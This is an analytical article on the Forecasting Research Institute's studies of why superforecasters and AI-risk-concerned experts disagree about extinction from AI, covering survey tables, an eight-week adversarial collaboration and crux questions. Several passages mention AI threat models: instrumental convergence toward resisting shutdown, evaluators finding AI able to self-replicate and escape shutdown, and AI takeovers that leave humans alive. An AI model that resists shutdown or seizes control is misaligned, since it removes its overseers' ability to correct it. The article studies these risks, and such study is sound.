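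FRI's survey after the tournament is a more direct test, because it asked people to assume that powerful AI would arrive. The superforecasters had given only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. (Their median date of 2060 was for "advanced AI", which FRI defined differently.) These are the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the 78 superforecasters and roughly two dozen experts who answered:

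| Assumption | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World output grows over 15% in one year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Assuming that AI would arrive raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, to 1%, so their doubts about AI progress did lower their original estimate. But 1% is still well below the 3% that experts gave without that assumption. It may even overstate the superforecasters' concern about AI, because the survey question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause, and 1% was also their tournament median for extinction from all causes.

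The share of the disagreement that came from views about AI progress depends on which assumption we use. McCluskey guessed that about half came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. If we assume explosive growth, the ratio falls from 8.9 to 3, which is about half of the gap in multiplicative terms, since 3 times 3 is 9. If we assume artificial general intelligence, it falls only to 6, so most of the gap remains. Few experts answered, so neither ratio is precise.

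A critic can reply that asking superforecasters to assume a date for artificial general intelligence couldn't give them an understanding of the technology. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may imagine a fairly tame machine when asked to assume that such intelligence exists. Some teams argued, for example, that nobody would give AI control of critical systems because people would see the danger. The superforecasters' answers for later dates suggest that they took the danger seriously but expected it to come more slowly. Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%, while the experts put it at 7%.

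## What happened when skeptical forecasters spent weeks on AI risk?

In April and May 2023, FRI had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debate that subject alone for eight weeks. FRI wanted to find out why the two sides in the tournament had stayed so far apart, and to check complaints that participants had put in too little time, had not heard the case for AI risk from people who could make it well, and had not understood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, presented the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

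FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

### The participants and their work

The skeptic group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed FRI's researchers or other participants. The concerned group had 11 members, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them all to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then through a wider search in and around effective altruism. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was partly a response to critics who thought the tournament's experts had not represented the worried side well.

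The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

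The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The typical skeptic therefore spent more time on AI alone than the tournament had asked people to spend on all its subjects combined. FRI also noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned group.

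### How far the estimates moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
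| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five of them raised their estimates, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

Few of those six credited the skeptics with changing their minds. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said this attention had made them less worried, including one whose forecast fell from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth moved some probability to outcomes in which AI takes control without killing nearly everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

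Changing the question didn't close the gap either. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require killing the last survivors in remote places. The skeptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

People in this kind of project often find it hard to say whether they changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Given these results, it is not strange that two months of argument led to little change in beliefs.

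### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end, FRI asked everyone to list the three best arguments made by each side, then compared how each group described its opponents' arguments with how the opponents described their own. The lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that the skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory with little real-world evidence. Both also wrote that the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, AI companies' incentives to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off because both would help it achieve that goal. One skeptic, writing from the concerned group's perspective, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

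Both groups' summaries had gaps. Alex Lawsen, one of the concerned participants, pointed out on the EA Forum that the skeptics left out the first argument on his side's list, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. FRI quoted only one person making that argument. The concerned group mostly missed the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, which turned out to be one of the biggest differences between the groups.

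FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, not whether that group understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some on both sides added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. People can be satisfied with polite opponents who misunderstood them, so the summaries are better evidence of understanding than the ratings.

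Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement caused the disagreement. They allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Karger went further, telling Rodriguez and Harris that he thought FRI could reject the idea, though he added that readers may disagree and should look at the arguments themselves. He saw no evidence that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours. No such evidence exists, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and some AI safety researchers have spent far longer than that on the subject.

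"Moderate" seems about right to me for the evidence on effort, but the study is a weaker test of whether the skeptics knew enough.

### Were these the right skeptics?

The Forecasting Research Institute summarized *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* on the EA Forum, where the replies soon turned to how the institute had chosen the skeptics. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament but not in this project, thought the result was bad news for the worried side. He reasoned that if a long, informal argument fails to persuade careful people who have spent many hours on it and have no stake in the answer, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters think. He did not claim that the skeptics' 0.12% was accurate.

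Lawsen replied that FRI had picked these people because they disagreed, and that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be much more informative than failing to convince ones chosen for their skepticism. He added that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better on the short-run geopolitical questions that superforecasters are known for. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, still thought the result was informative, because the skeptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their low initial forecasts by a few percentage points, but didn't.

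Mathers accepted the point about selection but cited the tournament, where FRI had not chosen superforecasters for their views and they had not changed their minds either. He argued that if a broad group did not change their minds in poor conditions, and a more skeptical group did not in good ones, then less skeptical forecasters probably would not have in good conditions either. This is plausible, but he has to guess about the less skeptical forecasters, who are the ones most likely to have changed their minds.

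The 1% cut-off was not very strict. The superforecasters' median in the tournament was 0.38%, so at least half of them would have qualified on their estimates alone. A bigger problem for the test is that FRI also chose people for the quality of their reasoning, so it was unlikely to invite the superforecasters the critics had complained about, who skimmed the material or copied a number. The study gives good evidence that a careful skeptic can hear the case for AI risk at length and remain a skeptic, but much less evidence about how a careless one would have responded.

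FRI had no comparison group, such as skeptics who read for 80 hours without debating anyone, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news about GPT-4. With only 11 people on each side, inviting a couple of different people could also have changed the medians.

Summarising an argument doesn't require technical knowledge either. One skeptic, answering a question about the future price of computing power, wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here", and another said much the same. In eight weeks of essays and calls, the skeptics could learn why people worry about AI without learning how AI training works. Mathers himself said his inference would be weaker if the case for AI risk depended on technical knowledge that superforecasters lack.

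### What would have changed their minds?

If the skeptics' low estimates came from a poor grasp of where AI was heading, some development in the next few years ought to change them. FRI asked participants to look for such developments, which it called cruxes, and they produced about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and developed the most promising into four questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the risk from AI if it did.

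A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average to her current 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), as they must if her beliefs are consistent.

FRI scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For an event with probability *p*, that uncertainty is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero for someone who is certain and largest at 50%. In the example, the answer would remove about 5% of it. The best question FRI found for each concerned participant typically scored about the same, and the best for each skeptic typically scored nearly 10%.

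The question that did most to narrow the gap between the groups asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and escape shutdown in the real world. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The criteria may be hard to meet. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought that meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers.

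These are the median answers to that question and several others. Before considering any of the questions, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: AI risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
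| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Researchers find a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers go to war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 0.5% | 43% | 26% |

The skeptics put the chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems at twice the concerned group's estimate, and the chance that it would reach a coding milestone slightly higher. They expected less progress in robotics and in AI that writes AI. But by their own account, none of these advances would have raised their estimate of the risk much above 0.2%. This counts against the idea that they saw little risk only because they expected little of the technology, though the critics' reply to the tournament's follow-up survey applies here too.

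Evidence of dangerous behavior mattered more to the skeptics. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold. This had little effect on the expected gap, mainly because the skeptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance. If the concerned group's 25% is closer to the truth, the skeptics are much more likely to change their minds than they think. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that people may be bad at predicting how they will react to news, and that several surprises at once could change their views more than any single one. FRI had asked about each event separately.

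The skeptics' low starting estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Expecting little change is therefore partly a result of starting low, and doesn't show that a person has a closed mind.

More thought may have made a difference. FRI asked the question about replication and shutdown twice, with slightly different wording. After about ten minutes, the median skeptic said that a positive finding would put the risk at 0.25%. After about an hour, the answer was 1%. The skeptics' figure also rose, from 0.32% to 1.3%, on a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The samples are tiny and the wording changed, but both results fit the critics' view that quick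 answers about AI tend to be too low. The higher figures barely affected the skeptics' overall estimate, because the skeptics thought both events very unlikely.

Each group would also have learned a lot from its own side. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.10%. The critics think people who know little about AI should defer to those who know more, but these skeptics evidently did not think they should defer to alignment researchers.

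### Different timescales and different kinds of argument

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. At a constant yearly rate, 30% over a thousand years is about 2.7% by 2100. The skeptics gave far lower figures for the worst outcomes this century, so they seem to expect most of the danger later. The groups may agree less than they appear to, because one person could be thinking mainly of extinction and another mainly of misery.

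Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that machines would master physical work more slowly than mental work, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

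Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the EA Forum, found the question about replacing humans hard to interpret because it could include a future where people willingly defer to trustworthy AI advisers. He also thought FRI's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because an AI could seize control and leave many humans alive. Josh Rosenberg, who led the study, agreed that the question was highly imperfect, but thought the 405-year gap between the groups still indicated a major difference in how they expected the future to go.

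Rosenberg and colleagues saw a difference in worldview behind this. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

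Sanders suspected that this last difference came from the positions people were defending. A skeptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why, usually in several steps. Mathers agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter who has to make them. He also wanted to know whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to study that question next, among others, including whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.
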